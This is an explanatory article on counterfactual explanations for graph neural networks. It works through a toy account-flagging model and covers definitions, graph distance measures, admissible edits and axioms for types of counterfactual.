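# Graph counterfactual explanations for black-box graph neural networks

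## Graph neural networks and why their predictions are hard to explain

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. Chemists use GNNs to predict properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Payment companies use them to look for fraud, with accounts as nodes and transactions as edges. GNN predictions are often accurate, but it is often hard to tell what produced them. A graph counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input graph that would have changed the prediction, such as removing a bond from a molecule or a transaction from an account's history. The trained GNN being explained is called the target model (many papers write "oracle"), and the method that searches for the explanation is called the explainer.

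### From a graph to a prediction

Two matrices can describe a simple graph. For a graph with $n$ nodes, the adjacency matrix $A$ is $n \times n$, and its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has a row for each node and a column for each attribute, such as an atom's element or charge. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) uses this notation, as does most of the literature.

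Take a payment platform on which an account U has dealt with four others, a, b, c and d, who have had no dealings among themselves. The only attribute is a flag, say 1 if somebody has reported the account and 0 otherwise. Accounts a, b and c have flag 1; U and d have flag 0. With the nodes in the order U, a, b, c, d, the whole graph is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1&1&1\\1&0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad X=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\1\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

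$A$ is symmetric because "has dealt with" holds both ways. Payments run in one direction, but researchers often symmetrise such graphs anyway. *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2025) criticises this practice because it distorts the structure of transaction data. The people who build a graph also choose which pairs get an edge. Snapchat's engineers first connected users who were friends, then only users who had recently interacted. This change improved the company's friend-recommendation metrics by roughly 6 to 11 per cent, according to *GiGL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Snapchat's production graph has about 900 million nodes and 16.8 billion edges, with 249 features on each node and 19 on each edge.

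A GNN works through these data in rounds, or layers. Each node starts with its row of $X$ as its current vector, $h_v^{(0)}=x_v$. In layer $l$ the model then performs three operations, which Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, write in essentially this form:

$$m_{vu}^{(l)}=\text{MSG}\big(h_v^{(l-1)},h_u^{(l-1)},r_{vu}\big),\quad M_v^{(l)}=\text{AGG}\big(\{m_{vu}^{(l)}:u\in N(v)\}\big),\quad h_v^{(l)}=\text{UPDATE}\big(M_v^{(l)},h_v^{(l-1)}\big).$$

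MSG computes a message vector for each neighbour $u$ of node $v$ from the two nodes' current vectors and the relation $r_{vu}$ between them. AGG pools the messages from all of $v$'s neighbours $N(v)$ into one, for instance by taking their mean. UPDATE combines the pooled message with $v$'s own vector to give $v$'s new vector. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer et al., 2017) set out a scheme of this kind for molecules and showed that at least eight existing models fitted it. Architectures differ in their choice of these three functions. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), the message is the neighbour's vector, AGG is a mean and UPDATE applies learned weights. A graph attention network (GAT) also learns how much each neighbour's message should count.

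Strip out everything learned, keep one layer, and let each node count itself among its neighbours, and what remains is an average:

$$s(v)=\frac{x_v+\sum_{u\in N(v)}x_u}{1+|N(v)|},\qquad v\text{ is suspicious if }s(v)\ge 0.5.$$

Account U scores $(0+1+1+1+0)/5=3/5$, so the model labels it suspicious. A second account, V, has flag 1 and two neighbours, one with flag 1 and one with flag 0. It scores $(1+1+0)/3=2/3$ and gets the same label. These labels can be explained from the arithmetic, without an explainer. U and its four neighbours each contribute one fifth of their flag to U's score. Since U's own flag is 0, its label comes entirely from the accounts it has dealt with, whereas V's own flag contributes to its label.

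A second layer averages the first layer's scores in the same way. If a, b, c and d have dealt only with U, the first layer gives U 3/5, gives a, b and c 1/2 each, and gives d 0. The second layer averages these to 0.42, so U is no longer labelled suspicious. If a, b and c have also dealt with three other accounts, one each, and all three have flag 1, the first-layer scores of a, b and c rise to 2/3. U's final score then rises to 0.52, and U is labelled suspicious again because of three accounts it has never dealt with.

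After one layer, a node's vector depends on its neighbours' features. In the next layer, the neighbours' vectors already depend on their own neighbours, so after $L$ layers the node's vector depends on everything within $L$ steps, the $L$-hop neighbourhood. Ying and colleagues build their method on the observation that this part of the graph, with its features, fully determines the prediction at the node. Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) call it the inference subgraph in *GNNX-BENCH*. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) uses a stricter version, the computation graph, which has a separate copy of each node for each layer and edges only from copies in one layer to copies in the next. It leaves out an edge between two accounts that both lie exactly $L$ steps from U, because a message along that edge would need one more layer to reach U. An explainer can therefore ignore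 most of a billion-edge graph when it explains a single node, though the part that remains can still be large.

### Three prediction tasks

Labeling U is an example of node classification, in which the model predicts a node's class from its final vector. *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Malicious Account Detection* (2020) reports that the payment company Alipay used a GNN in this way to detect malicious accounts. In chemistry, node classification can predict which atoms of a drug molecule a liver enzyme will attack.

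Graph classification assigns one label to a whole graph. After the last layer, a readout function pools all the node vectors into a single vector, which the model classifies. Given a Reddit discussion as a graph of users and replies, the model might predict what kind of forum it came from. Ying and colleagues found star-shaped patterns important in such discussions. A chemical example that recurs throughout the explanation literature is predicting whether a molecule causes mutations. Kosan and colleagues use a set of 4,337 molecules labelled for this task.

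In link prediction, a model predicts whether an edge belongs between two nodes by comparing or combining their vectors. Snapchat recommends friends this way. Its GNN computes a vector for every recently active user each day, and a search for nearby vectors yields candidates. The first launch increased measures such as the number of new friendships by 7 to 12 per cent. In chemistry, the nodes can be drugs and the edges interactions between them. *Comprehensive evaluation of deep and graph learning on drug-drug interactions prediction* (2023) covers this problem. Each drug is also a graph of atoms and bonds, from which a GNN can compute the drug's vector.

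### What makes a working model unreadable

The averaging model has no weights. A typical trained layer looks more like

$$h_v^{(l)}=\sigma\Big(W^{(l)}\cdot\text{mean}\big(\{h_u^{(l-1)}:u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}\}\big)\Big),$$

where $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of numbers that training has set and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, for example one that turns negative values into zero. Multiplying by $W^{(l)}$ blends all the features, so that no entry of the new vector stands for the flag, or for the account's age, or for anything else with a name. The next layer blends the blends. Because of $\sigma$, the effect of one neighbour's flag is no longer a fixed fifth: it can be large, nil or negative depending on what the other neighbours look like.

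A single GNN prediction can also depend on a lot of input. If an account has fifteen contacts, each with fifteen further contacts of its own, a two-layer GNN draws on 241 accounts. With 249 features per account, as at Snapchat, the prediction for one person rests on about 60,000 numbers, not counting the edges. The model itself can still be small. *Empowering Credit Risk Detection in Weixin Pay with Billion-Scale Deep Graph Learning* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for detecting credit fraud at Weixin Pay, Tencent's payment service in China. It has two message-passing layers and vectors of 64 numbers, plus a component that takes in the previous three months. Zhao and colleagues remark that GNNs have so few parameters that ordinary processors can run them at scale. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how opaque a GNN is, because the opacity comes mostly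 from the mixing of inputs, which a small model does as thoroughly as a large one.

### What "black box" means

Papers on GNNs routinely call their models black boxes, a term that covers at least three situations. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which argues for using interpretable models instead, distinguishes functions too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that are proprietary. Pedreschi's *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) makes nearly the same distinction. The third situation concerns access to the model and matters mostly to people who write explainers.

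Suppose the platform runs the averaging model and keeps it secret, so the holder of account U learns only the label. An employee could explain the decision in a sentence, and publishing the formula would solve the problem. The platform has the information the holder lacks, so an explanation is a partial disclosure, and the holder has to trust that it comes from the model the platform really runs.

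Suppose instead that the platform publishes everything, but the model is a trained GNN. The holder can download the weights and recompute the score exactly, but still not know why it is high. The company's engineers don't know either. An explanation has to reduce 60,000 numbers to a few that a person can take in, and those few may misrepresent the rest. Kosan and colleagues call GNNs black boxes in this sense, and Rudin uses the term the same way for deep learning models in general.

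An outside auditor may only be able to submit graphs to a service and receive predictions, without access to the model's weights. The auditor then has to learn about the model by altering the graph, submitting it again and comparing the predictions. Kakkad and colleagues use "black-box" for explainers that need only this kind of access and "white-box" for those that need the model's internals, such as its weights or its gradients (the rates at which the output varies with the input). A model that can only be queried may still be simple. For example, a modest number of well-chosen queries would reveal the averaging formula. Query-only access is also more awkward for graphs than for other data, because to get a prediction for U, the auditor must also submit the records of a, b, c and d, which belong to other people.

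A single system can be a black box in all of these senses, depending on who is looking, and an explanation that helps one of these people may be useless to another. Rudin cautions that, whoever the explanation is for, "explanation" in this literature refers to how the model works, not how the world works. The fact that three of U's four contacts have flags explains U's label, but it doesn't establish whether U has defrauded anybody.

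### What the graph adds

An ordinary credit model rejects an applicant based on that applicant's row of attributes, so the reason for the rejection is somewhere in the row. Account U's row contains a single 0. U's own features cannot explain its label, because the label depends on other accounts and on the edges that lead to them. Ying and colleagues give the example of an imaginary social network in which the model predicts that a person will take up basketball because many friends in one part of that person's circle enjoy ball games.

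Real systems have accounts like U. The Weixin Pay graph links users to "risk events", such as an adverse credit record, and Liu and colleagues count it as a strength that their model can identify users who look normal at present but connect to sources of risk through chains of edges. Their evidence for this strength is weaker than their evidence for the model overall. They report AUC, the probability (here in per cent) that the model ranks a randomly chosen risky user above a randomly chosen normal one, so 50 is chance. The GNN scored 81.6 on users who already had fraud records. It scored 65.7 on users who looked normal but turned fraudulent within the next 90 days, whose own records offer the least to explain a prediction. A standard method that used no graph scored slightly higher on this second group, at 66.1, although the GNN did better on another measure.

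Edges can also matter jointly. In *TED*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026) detect tax evasion, and one pattern that suggests it is a pair of companies that trade with each other while the same person has invested in both. Trading and investing are each normal, but the combination is suspicious. Xu and colleagues found that companies connected to a known evader by patterns of this type were about 200 to 7,000 per cent more likely to be evaders themselves than companies connected by simpler kinds of proximity. An explainer that scored the edges one at a time could easily miss this. Ying and colleagues give the example of cycles, where an edge may matter only if another path closes the loop, so the joint effect is not a sum of individual effects. An explainer therefore has to search combinations of edges, and there are too many to check them all. The 241 accounts in the Snapchat-sized example need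 at least 240 edges to connect them, and 240 edges have about $10^{72}$ subsets.

Ying and colleagues reject attention weights as explanations, even though using them would avoid the search. A graph attention network gives each edge a weight that is the same whichever node's prediction is being explained, but an edge can be decisive for one node and irrelevant to another. Kakkad and colleagues add that features and edges need to be explained together, and that an approach that suits a single node may not suit a whole graph.

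### Does opacity keep GNNs out of use?

Researchers usually justify work on explanations by its practical stakes. Kosan and colleagues write that lack of interpretability is a significant barrier to adopting GNNs in healthcare, finance and law enforcement. Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations*, attribute the "limited adoption" of deep networks in health and finance to their opacity and call GNNs unsuitable for supporting decisions in critical domains. Neither paper gives adoption figures, and the claim needs checking against what companies and agencies have done.

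In finance, the claim that opacity deters adoption does not hold in general. Alipay's system was detecting tens of thousands of malicious accounts a day on a platform with more than 400 million users. When the fraud detector *Grad* (2025) was tested at WeChat Pay, the international name for Tencent's Weixin Pay, it had to beat a graph-based model already in operation. Liu and colleagues ran their Weixin Pay model on half of the traffic for 30 days. It scored 63.2 on a scale where 100 means perfect separation of risky from normal users, against 62.9 and 62.1 for the existing models. Users it rates as high-risk with high confidence face immediate intervention, and those in the middle go on a watchlist. These examples all come from Chinese payment platforms, so opacity may still deter, say, a European bank. But GNN decisions already affect many people, who need explanations whether or not these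 would help the technology spread.

Engineers tend to attribute slow adoption to scale instead. Zhao and colleagues say that industrial use of GNNs lagged because they were difficult to run on very large graphs, and Liu and colleagues also call scale the bottleneck. *Ignoring Directionality* starts from the opposite premise to Kosan and colleagues, that GNNs are increasingly used where decisions affect lives, and argues that better explanations are needed for that reason.

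There is little public evidence of GNN use in law enforcement. *Deep Learning Criminal Networks* (2023) used Brazilian criminal intelligence data to predict whether the tie between two people was criminal, non-criminal or mixed, but this was research on police data rather than police use. Xu and colleagues come closer to a deployment, saying they applied their model to the risk-management system of a tax bureau in China, though the accuracy they report comes from two human-labelled datasets. Police forces have reasons not to publicise their tools, so the lack of published deployments is weak evidence that opacity, or anything else, has kept them from using GNNs.

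Health best fits the claim that graph neural networks are little used in practice because they are opaque, though the evidence supports the lack of use better than the explanation. In *Medical Applications of Graph Convolutional Networks Using Electronic Health Records*, Hoyt, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 studies that had appeared by April 2024, many of them using public benchmark data from intensive-care units, and they describe use in real-world care as something still to be achieved. Of the 25 studies, 68 per cent reported problems with data, 60 per cent problems with the model and 28 per cent problems with application. Hoyt and colleagues single out heterogeneous data, models that generalise poorly and the difficulty of fitting them into clinical work. Opacity may well contribute to the last of these, but the figures don't show that it is the main barrier.

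## What a graph counterfactual explanation is

### Counterfactual explanations for ordinary data

Researchers used counterfactuals to explain predictions about tabular data before they applied them to graphs. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that a lender who rejects an applicant should tell them, for example, that their income was £30,000 and that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The applicant doesn't need to understand the model to follow this explanation, and the lender doesn't need to publish the model. The general form of the explanation is that the model returned score $p$ because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned $p'$ if they had had other values. Many different changes may lead to $p'$. The ideal explanation gives the smallest change, which Wachter and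 colleagues call the "closest possible world", a phrase from the philosophy of counterfactuals.

The word "counterfactual" has a related meaning in causal inference. *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the outcome that somebody would have had under a treatment they did not receive. Nobody can observe that outcome, because a patient either took the drug or didn't. But anybody with access to a model can change the input and run the model again. Counterfactual explanations of models are therefore much easier to check than counterfactual claims about the world, but they also establish less. Wachter and colleagues treat the input variables as independent, so that income can rise while everything else stays the same. They argue that accurate causal models are very hard to build and that people can use the explanations without one, for instance to spot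 errors in their own data.

Which change is smallest depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and law school admission test score, with 0 as the average prediction. For one student with a GPA of 2.7, a test score of 18.3 and a prediction of −0.57, they looked for the smallest change that would have raised the prediction to 0. When they measured distance as the sum of squared changes, the answer was a GPA of 8.4 and a test score of 20.6. When they instead divided each change by the amount that variable typically varies among students (its median absolute deviation) and summed the absolute values, the answer was a test score of 34.9 with the GPA unchanged.

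No college awards a GPA of 8.4, but it is the correct answer under the distance measure the search used. GPAs span a few points and test scores span dozens, so a very large change in GPA counted as a small one. The search also had to be limited to possible inputs. The data code race as 0 or 1, but the search proposed a race of −1 for this student until Wachter and colleagues restricted the variable to those two values.

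### The definition for graphs

A counterfactual explanation for a graph needs the same two choices, a distance and a rule about what is possible. Let $\Phi$ be the target model, $G$ the input graph and $d$ the distance between two graphs. Let $\mathcal{A}(G)$ be the set of admissible graphs, meaning those that an explainer may propose in place of $G$. A counterfactual graph is then

$$G^{*}\in\arg\min_{G'\in\mathcal{A}(G)}d(G,G')\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Phi(G')\neq\Phi(G).$$

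A graph counterfactual explanation is the closest admissible graph to the input graph for which the model gives a different prediction. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) and *COMBINEX* (Giorgi, Silvestri and Tolomei, 2025) state the problem in essentially this form, although most explainers replace the strict condition on the prediction with a penalty that is easier to optimise.

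The explanation is the difference between the two graphs, $\Delta=G^{*}-G$. Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2022), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, distinguish the explanation from the counterfactual graph $G^{*}$, but many papers use "counterfactual" for both. The distinction matters to the person who receives the explanation, because a counterfactual graph for an account might contain hundreds of accounts, nearly all unchanged, while the explanation might be two edges.

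Suppose account U's contacts a, b and c are flagged (flag 1) and its contact d is clean (flag 0). The threshold for "suspicious" is still 0.5, and an explainer may add or delete edges but may not change the flags.

| Change to U's edges | Number of edits | U's score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3/5 | suspicious |
| Delete one flagged contact | 1 | 2/4 | suspicious |
| Delete d | 1 | 3/4 | suspicious |
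| Add one clean contact | 1 | 3/6 | suspicious |
| Add one flagged contact | 1 | 4/6 | suspicious |
| Delete two flagged contacts | 2 | 1/3 | not suspicious |
| Delete one flagged contact, add one clean | 2 | 2/5 | not suspicious |
| Add two clean contacts | 2 | 3/7 | not suspicious |

No single edit changes U's label, because the best ones only lower its score to exactly 0.5, but several pairs of edits do. For example, deleting the edges to a and b changes U's row of the adjacency matrix from $(0,1,1,1,1)$ to $(0,0,0,1,1)$. The difference, $(0,-1,-1,0,0)$, means that if U had not dealt with a and b, the model would not have labelled it suspicious.

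### Variants of the definition

The condition $\Phi(G')\neq\Phi(G)$ is met when $G'$ gets any class other than that of $G$. Giorgi and colleagues also give a version that requires a chosen class $y_t$, so the condition becomes $\Phi(G')=y_t$. The two versions are the same when there are only two labels, but they can require different edits when there are more. Suppose the platform labels accounts "suspicious" at scores of 0.5 or more, "watch" from 0.3 up to 0.5 and "clear" below 0.3. All the successful pairs of edits in the table then move U to "watch". Getting to "clear" takes three edits, such as deleting a, b and c (a score of 0) or deleting two of them and adding a clean contact (a score of 1/4).

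Prado-Romero and colleagues found that most papers in this field never define a counterfactual formally and only state a loss function to minimise. They propose a general definition that collects the closest graphs for every other class:

$$\mathcal{E}(G)=\bigcup_{c'\neq\Phi(G)}\ \arg\min_{G'\in\mathcal{A}(G),\ \Phi(G')=c'}d(G,G').$$

(They write it as maximising similarity, which is equivalent.) For U, this set contains the two-edit graphs classified as "watch" and the three-edit graphs classified as "clear". They also define a global minimum, the closest counterfactual across all classes, which would exclude every "clear" graph. The set is more useful to an account holder who wants the label removed entirely.

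When a model predicts a quantity, such as a molecule's solubility, almost any edit to the graph changes the prediction a little. Prado-Romero and colleagues therefore require the prediction to change by at least a threshold $t$, written $D(\Phi(G),\Phi(G'))\ge t$, where $D$ is a distance between predictions. A distance has no direction, so a rise counts as much as a fall. If the prediction is U's score and $t$ is 0.12, the only single edge edit that qualifies is deleting d, which raises the score from 0.60 to 0.75. To find edits that lower a score, one must also require the prediction to fall.

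When a prediction concerns one node or one link, Prado-Romero and colleagues advise that the changed graph should still contain it. Otherwise an explainer could delete U, leaving no label to compare. A friend recommender scores pairs of users who are not yet connected, so the natural equivalent is to keep both users.

De Sanctis and colleagues add an optional penalty for changing the labels of other nodes, which would affect the choice of counterfactual for U. Clearing a's flag lowers U's score to 2/5, so it is a counterfactual with one edit. But if a has dealt only with U, this edit also lowers a's score from 1/2 to 0 and changes a's label. Deleting U's edges to a and b changes only U's label.

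A counterfactual explanation can also be defined for many inputs at once. Prado-Romero and colleagues describe GCFExplainer, which looks for a small set of $k$ graphs such that as many inputs as possible are within a distance $\theta$ of at least one of them. The set gives a rough picture of what separates one class from another, but the graph in it nearest to a particular input may be far from that input's closest counterfactual.

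### Measuring the distance between graphs

The simplest distance is a count of edits:

$$d(G,G')=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}|A_{ij}-A'_{ij}|+\sum_{i,k}|X_{ik}-X'_{ik}|.$$

The factor of one half is there because each undirected edge fills two entries of the adjacency matrix. Lucic and colleagues use only the first term because their method doesn't change features, and their distance is the number of edges removed. De Sanctis and colleagues add the sizes of the edge changes and the feature changes. Giorgi and colleagues use a weighted sum, multiplying the edge part by $1-\alpha$ and the feature part by $\alpha$.

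The explanation depends on the weight $\alpha$. For U, clearing a's flag counts as a change of size $\alpha$, and deleting two edges counts as a change of size $2(1-\alpha)$. Clearing the flag is the smaller change when $\alpha$ is below 2/3, and deleting the edges is smaller when it is above. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, the explanation for U's label is that somebody reported a. At 0.7, it is that U dealt with both a and b. Which change should count as smaller can't be determined from the graph alone. It depends on what the explanation is for, much as the law student's answer depended on how many test points equal one point of GPA.

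Counting entry by entry also assumes that node 3 in one graph corresponds to node 3 in the other. This holds when an explainer edits the input directly, but not when an explainer such as CLEAR generates a whole new graph, whose nodes come out in a different order and must then be matched to the input's nodes. Graph edit distance avoids this assumption. It is the smallest number of edits that turns one graph into the other under the best possible matching of nodes. Finding this matching makes the distance NP-hard to compute exactly, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, so programs approximate it for all but small graphs.

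Whether node identities should count depends on the subject. If the accounts have names, deleting U's edges to a and b, to a and c, or to b and c gives three different counterfactual graphs. If only flags and connections matter, all three are the same graph. Chemists distinguish carbon atoms only by position, so ignoring identities suits molecules, but account holders care a lot about which of their contacts an explanation concerns.

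Chemists often use Tanimoto similarity, which compares molecules by their parts. A program lists the small fragments present in each molecule, and the similarity is the number of fragments the two share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$T(G,G')=\frac{|F\cap F'|}{|F\cup F'|},$$

where $F$ and $F'$ are the two lists. One of the molecular explainers that Prado-Romero and colleagues review looks for the molecule with the highest Tanimoto similarity to the input among those with a different prediction. This measure can disagree with a count of edits, because one edit in the middle of a small molecule alters many of its fragments. Suppose an edit to a molecule with 20 fragments replaces 8 of them. The similarity is then 12/28, or 0.43. If two edits to a molecule with 60 fragments replace 12, the similarity is 48/72, or 0.67, so the molecule with more edits counts as closer to its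 original.

Other distances compare vectors that a neural network or similar method computes from the graphs. MEG, another molecular explainer, uses the target model's own vectors. De Sanctis and colleagues use the angle between vectors, averaged over ten general-purpose methods for producing them. They report that their explainer, XPlore, generally makes many edits while keeping the graphs similar by this measure. They regard that as a good result, which departs from the idea that the best explanation has the fewest edits. A drawback is that a person can count edits but can't easily tell why two vectors are close.

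### Which edits are admissible

Lucic and colleagues allow only edge deletions. They leave features unchanged because they think an explanation should change the relationships between instances rather than the instances themselves, and because some datasets have no features. Allowing only deletions also keeps the search for a single node's explanation inside its $L$-hop neighbourhood. If an explainer could add edges, any node in the graph could become a neighbour, which on Snapchat's graph means about 900 million candidates.

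Deleting edges alone cannot clear account V, which has its own flag, one flagged contact and one clean one. Deleting the flagged contact gives 1/2, which is still suspicious. Deleting the clean contact, or both contacts, gives 1. This table compares V with U as the set of admissible edits changes.

| Admissible edits | Smallest counterfactual for U | Smallest counterfactual for V |
|---|---|---|
| Delete edges | 2 edits: delete two flagged contacts (1/3) | none exists |
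| Delete or add edges | 2 edits: any of the three pairs above | 2 edits: add two clean contacts (2/5), or delete the flagged one and add a clean one (1/3) |
| Change the account's own flag | none exists | 1 edit: clear V's flag (1/3) |
| Change anybody's flag | 1 edit: clear the flag of a, b or c (2/5) | 1 edit: clear V's flag or its flagged contact's (1/3) |

For the same model, an explainer that only deletes edges would explain U but fail on V, while one that only changes an account's own attributes, as explainers for ordinary data do, would do the reverse.

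The problem isn't limited to such a small example. Prado-Romero and colleagues describe a model that detects whether a graph contains a cycle. A tree has no cycle, and deletion can't create one. De Sanctis and colleagues tested explainers on a dataset of trees and graphs with cycles. CF-GNNExplainer and CF², which were limited to deletion, each changed the prediction for 50.04 per cent of the graphs. XPlore changed it for 99.7 per cent when it could both add and delete edges. The identical scores of the two deletion-only methods suggest that they had reached the limit of what deletion can do, probably because about half the graphs were trees. Being able to add edges doesn't guarantee success, since D4Explainer can do so and changed the prediction for only 44.8 per cent.

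Deletion-only methods have been particularly common for explaining predictions about single nodes, including cases like V that need a different kind of change. Prado-Romero and colleagues compare fifteen methods. Nine can add edges, but all nine explain predictions about whole graphs or pairs of graphs. None of the five that explain single nodes can add an edge, although two can alter features. *ATEX-CF* (2026) still describes deletion as the dominant approach, but it lists several recent single-node explainers that add edges. It argues that addition is most useful where deletion finds no counterfactual.

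Adding an edge can also be more informative than deleting one, even when deletion yields an explanation. Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, give an example from medicine. A model uses a network of known drug interactions to predict that drugs A and B are safe together. An explainer that only removes edges can show which known interactions most influenced this prediction. An explainer that adds edges may find that the model would predict a higher risk of a hypersensitivity reaction if A interacted with a third drug, C. If the patient already takes C and nobody has good data on A with C, a doctor has a reason to investigate.

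The example is hypothetical, and Villia and colleagues don't run a model on it. It works because a missing edge means different things in the two networks. Drug networks are incomplete because testing every pair is expensive and could harm patients, so a missing edge often means that nobody has checked. On the payment platform, a missing edge means for certain that two accounts have had no dealings. Adding an edge there describes dealings that didn't happen, whereas adding one to the drug network may describe a real link that the data lack.

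The search can change features as well as edges. De Sanctis and colleagues tested XPlore on AIDS, a set of molecules. It changed 0.3 per cent of predictions with edge edits alone and 30.3 per cent when it could also change atom features freely. Changing features raises the question of which values are possible, as the race variable did for Wachter and colleagues, since an atom can't be 40 per cent nitrogen, for example. Giorgi and colleagues handle discrete and continuous features separately and keep each within its allowed range.

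Adding or removing nodes matters most in chemistry, where replacing a group of atoms usually changes the number of atoms. Removing an atom also removes its bonds, so the removal can be counted as a single edit or as one edit for the atom and one for each bond. This choice affects which counterfactual is closest. Four of the fifteen methods in the survey by Prado-Romero and colleagues both add and remove nodes, and three of those four work only on molecules.

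Bonds also have types, such as single, double and aromatic. Changing a double bond to a single one doesn't alter the 0s and 1s of the adjacency matrix, so an explainer that edits only that matrix can't make this change. It can only remove the bond, which may split the molecule in two. Explainers made for chemistry avoid this by choosing from edits that produce valid molecules. General-purpose explainers usually don't, so whether the resulting graph could occur in reality (its plausibility) has to be assessed separately.

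### Too few counterfactuals, or too many

If every graph were admissible and the model gave at least two different labels, a counterfactual would always exist, because some graph would have another label. When the rules restrict the edits, a graph may have no counterfactual, as happened with V. So when an explainer fails, either no counterfactual existed within the rules or the search missed one. The 50.04 per cent figure looks like the first case. For most real datasets, nobody knows how many failures are of each kind, because finding out would mean checking every admissible graph.

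The opposite problem arises when an explainer can add edges. Suppose the platform has 1,000 clean accounts that U has never dealt with. There are 3 ways to delete two of U's flagged contacts, 3,000 ways to swap a flagged contact for a clean one and 499,500 ways to add two clean contacts. All 502,503 resulting graphs are two edits from the original, so which one an explainer returns depends on something other than distance, such as the order in which it searches.

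The holder of U learns different things from these answers. "You dealt with a and b" identifies the contacts that raised the score. "You haven't dealt with these two strangers" is just as true of the model but identifies nothing about U's history. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals, partly because a single one may depend on something the person can't change. The definition by Prado-Romero and colleagues includes all the closest graphs for each class, which gives the holder of U half a million explanations. Somebody still has to select a few, and counting edits gives no criterion for choosing them.

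### Five types of counterfactual

The definitions so far differ in their distance and admissible edits. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) show that definitions can differ more deeply, in what a counterfactual claims. They study classifiers whose input is a finite list of features, each with finitely many values. Their explainer takes a classifier and an input and returns a set of partial descriptions such as "temperature: mild". They state nine axioms, which are properties one might want an explainer to have.

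Three of these are general. Success means that the explainer always returns an explanation, Non-Triviality means that it never returns an empty one, and Equivalence means that inputs with the same class get the same explanations.

Feasibility, Coreness and Sceptical Validity concern explanations made of values that the input already has. Feasibility means that the explanation contains only such values. Coreness is stricter and allows only values that every input of the same class has. Under Sceptical Validity, changing all the values in the explanation and nothing else changes the class, whatever the new values are.

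The last three concern new values. Novelty means that the explanation contains nothing the input already has. Weak Validity means that putting the new values into this input changes its class. Strong Validity means that every possible input with those values has a different class from this input.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that no explainer can satisfy certain combinations of axioms for every classifier and every input. All seven combinations they list include Success, which requires the explainer to always return an explanation, so each conflict disappears if the explainer may sometimes return nothing. One impossible combination is Success, Novelty and Strong Validity. Their appendix shows why with a classifier that has two on/off features and three classes: both off, exactly one on, and both on. Take the input in which only the second feature is on. The new values available are "first feature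 on" and "second feature off". Neither value guarantees a different class, and using both doesn't either, because the input in which only the first feature is on has both values and belongs to the same class. The explainer must either return nothing or give a weaker guarantee.

The axioms lead to five types of counterfactual, which Amgoud and Cooper illustrate with a classifier that picks an outing for a friend. It chooses the beach if the weather is hot. It chooses the mountains if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it chooses the cinema. The table gives the short explanations of each type for a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, when the classifier chooses the mountains.

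| Type | Axioms that define it | Claim | Explanations for "mountains" | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Coreness, Non-Triviality | No input without this value has this class | none (for "beach": hot) | no |
| Sceptical necessary reason | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | Changing this value, to anything else, changes the class here | mild; climbing | no |
| Global sufficient reason | Strong Validity | No input with this value has this class | hot; reading | yes |
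| Sceptical sufficient reason | Novelty, Strong Validity | The same, using only values this input lacks | hot; reading | no |
| Credulous sufficient reason | Novelty, Weak Validity | Putting this value into this input changes its class | hot; freezing; reading; skiing | yes |

"Freezing" shows how the last type differs from the others. This friend likes climbing, so on a freezing day she would go to the cinema. But a friend who likes skiing would go to the mountains, so the cold doesn't rule out the mountains in general.

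According to Amgoud and Cooper, nearly all existing explainers, including the method of Wachter and colleagues, produce credulous sufficient reasons. These explainers rank all the changes that alter the class, by the number of features changed or by some distance, and return the top ones. They differ only in the ranking. Amgoud and Cooper conclude that necessary reasons suit people better when they exist, because a short reason such as "the temperature was mild" covers every alternative temperature. They base this on earlier research showing that people prefer short explanations, and did not test the five types on people.

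They do not discuss graphs, so applying their types to graphs is an inference. It works best if the nodes and features are fixed and only edges can change. Each possible edge is then a feature with two values, present or absent. Changing an edge "to anything else" therefore means switching it to the other value, so a sceptical necessary reason and a credulous sufficient reason describe the same edits. The inference fails for explainers that add nodes, because the list of features is no longer fixed, and for features that vary continuously.

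The difference between credulous and sceptical sufficient reasons carries over, and it affects U. Suppose the platform consists only of U, a, b, c and d. Deleting the edges to a and b clears U only while U keeps its edge to d. If U later loses d as well, its score is 1/2 and the label comes back, so the two deletions are a credulous reason. Deleting the edges to a, b and c gives a score of 0 with or without d, so this is a sceptical reason. It takes three edits instead of two, so an explainer that minimises edits will never return it, although the holder of U might well prefer it.

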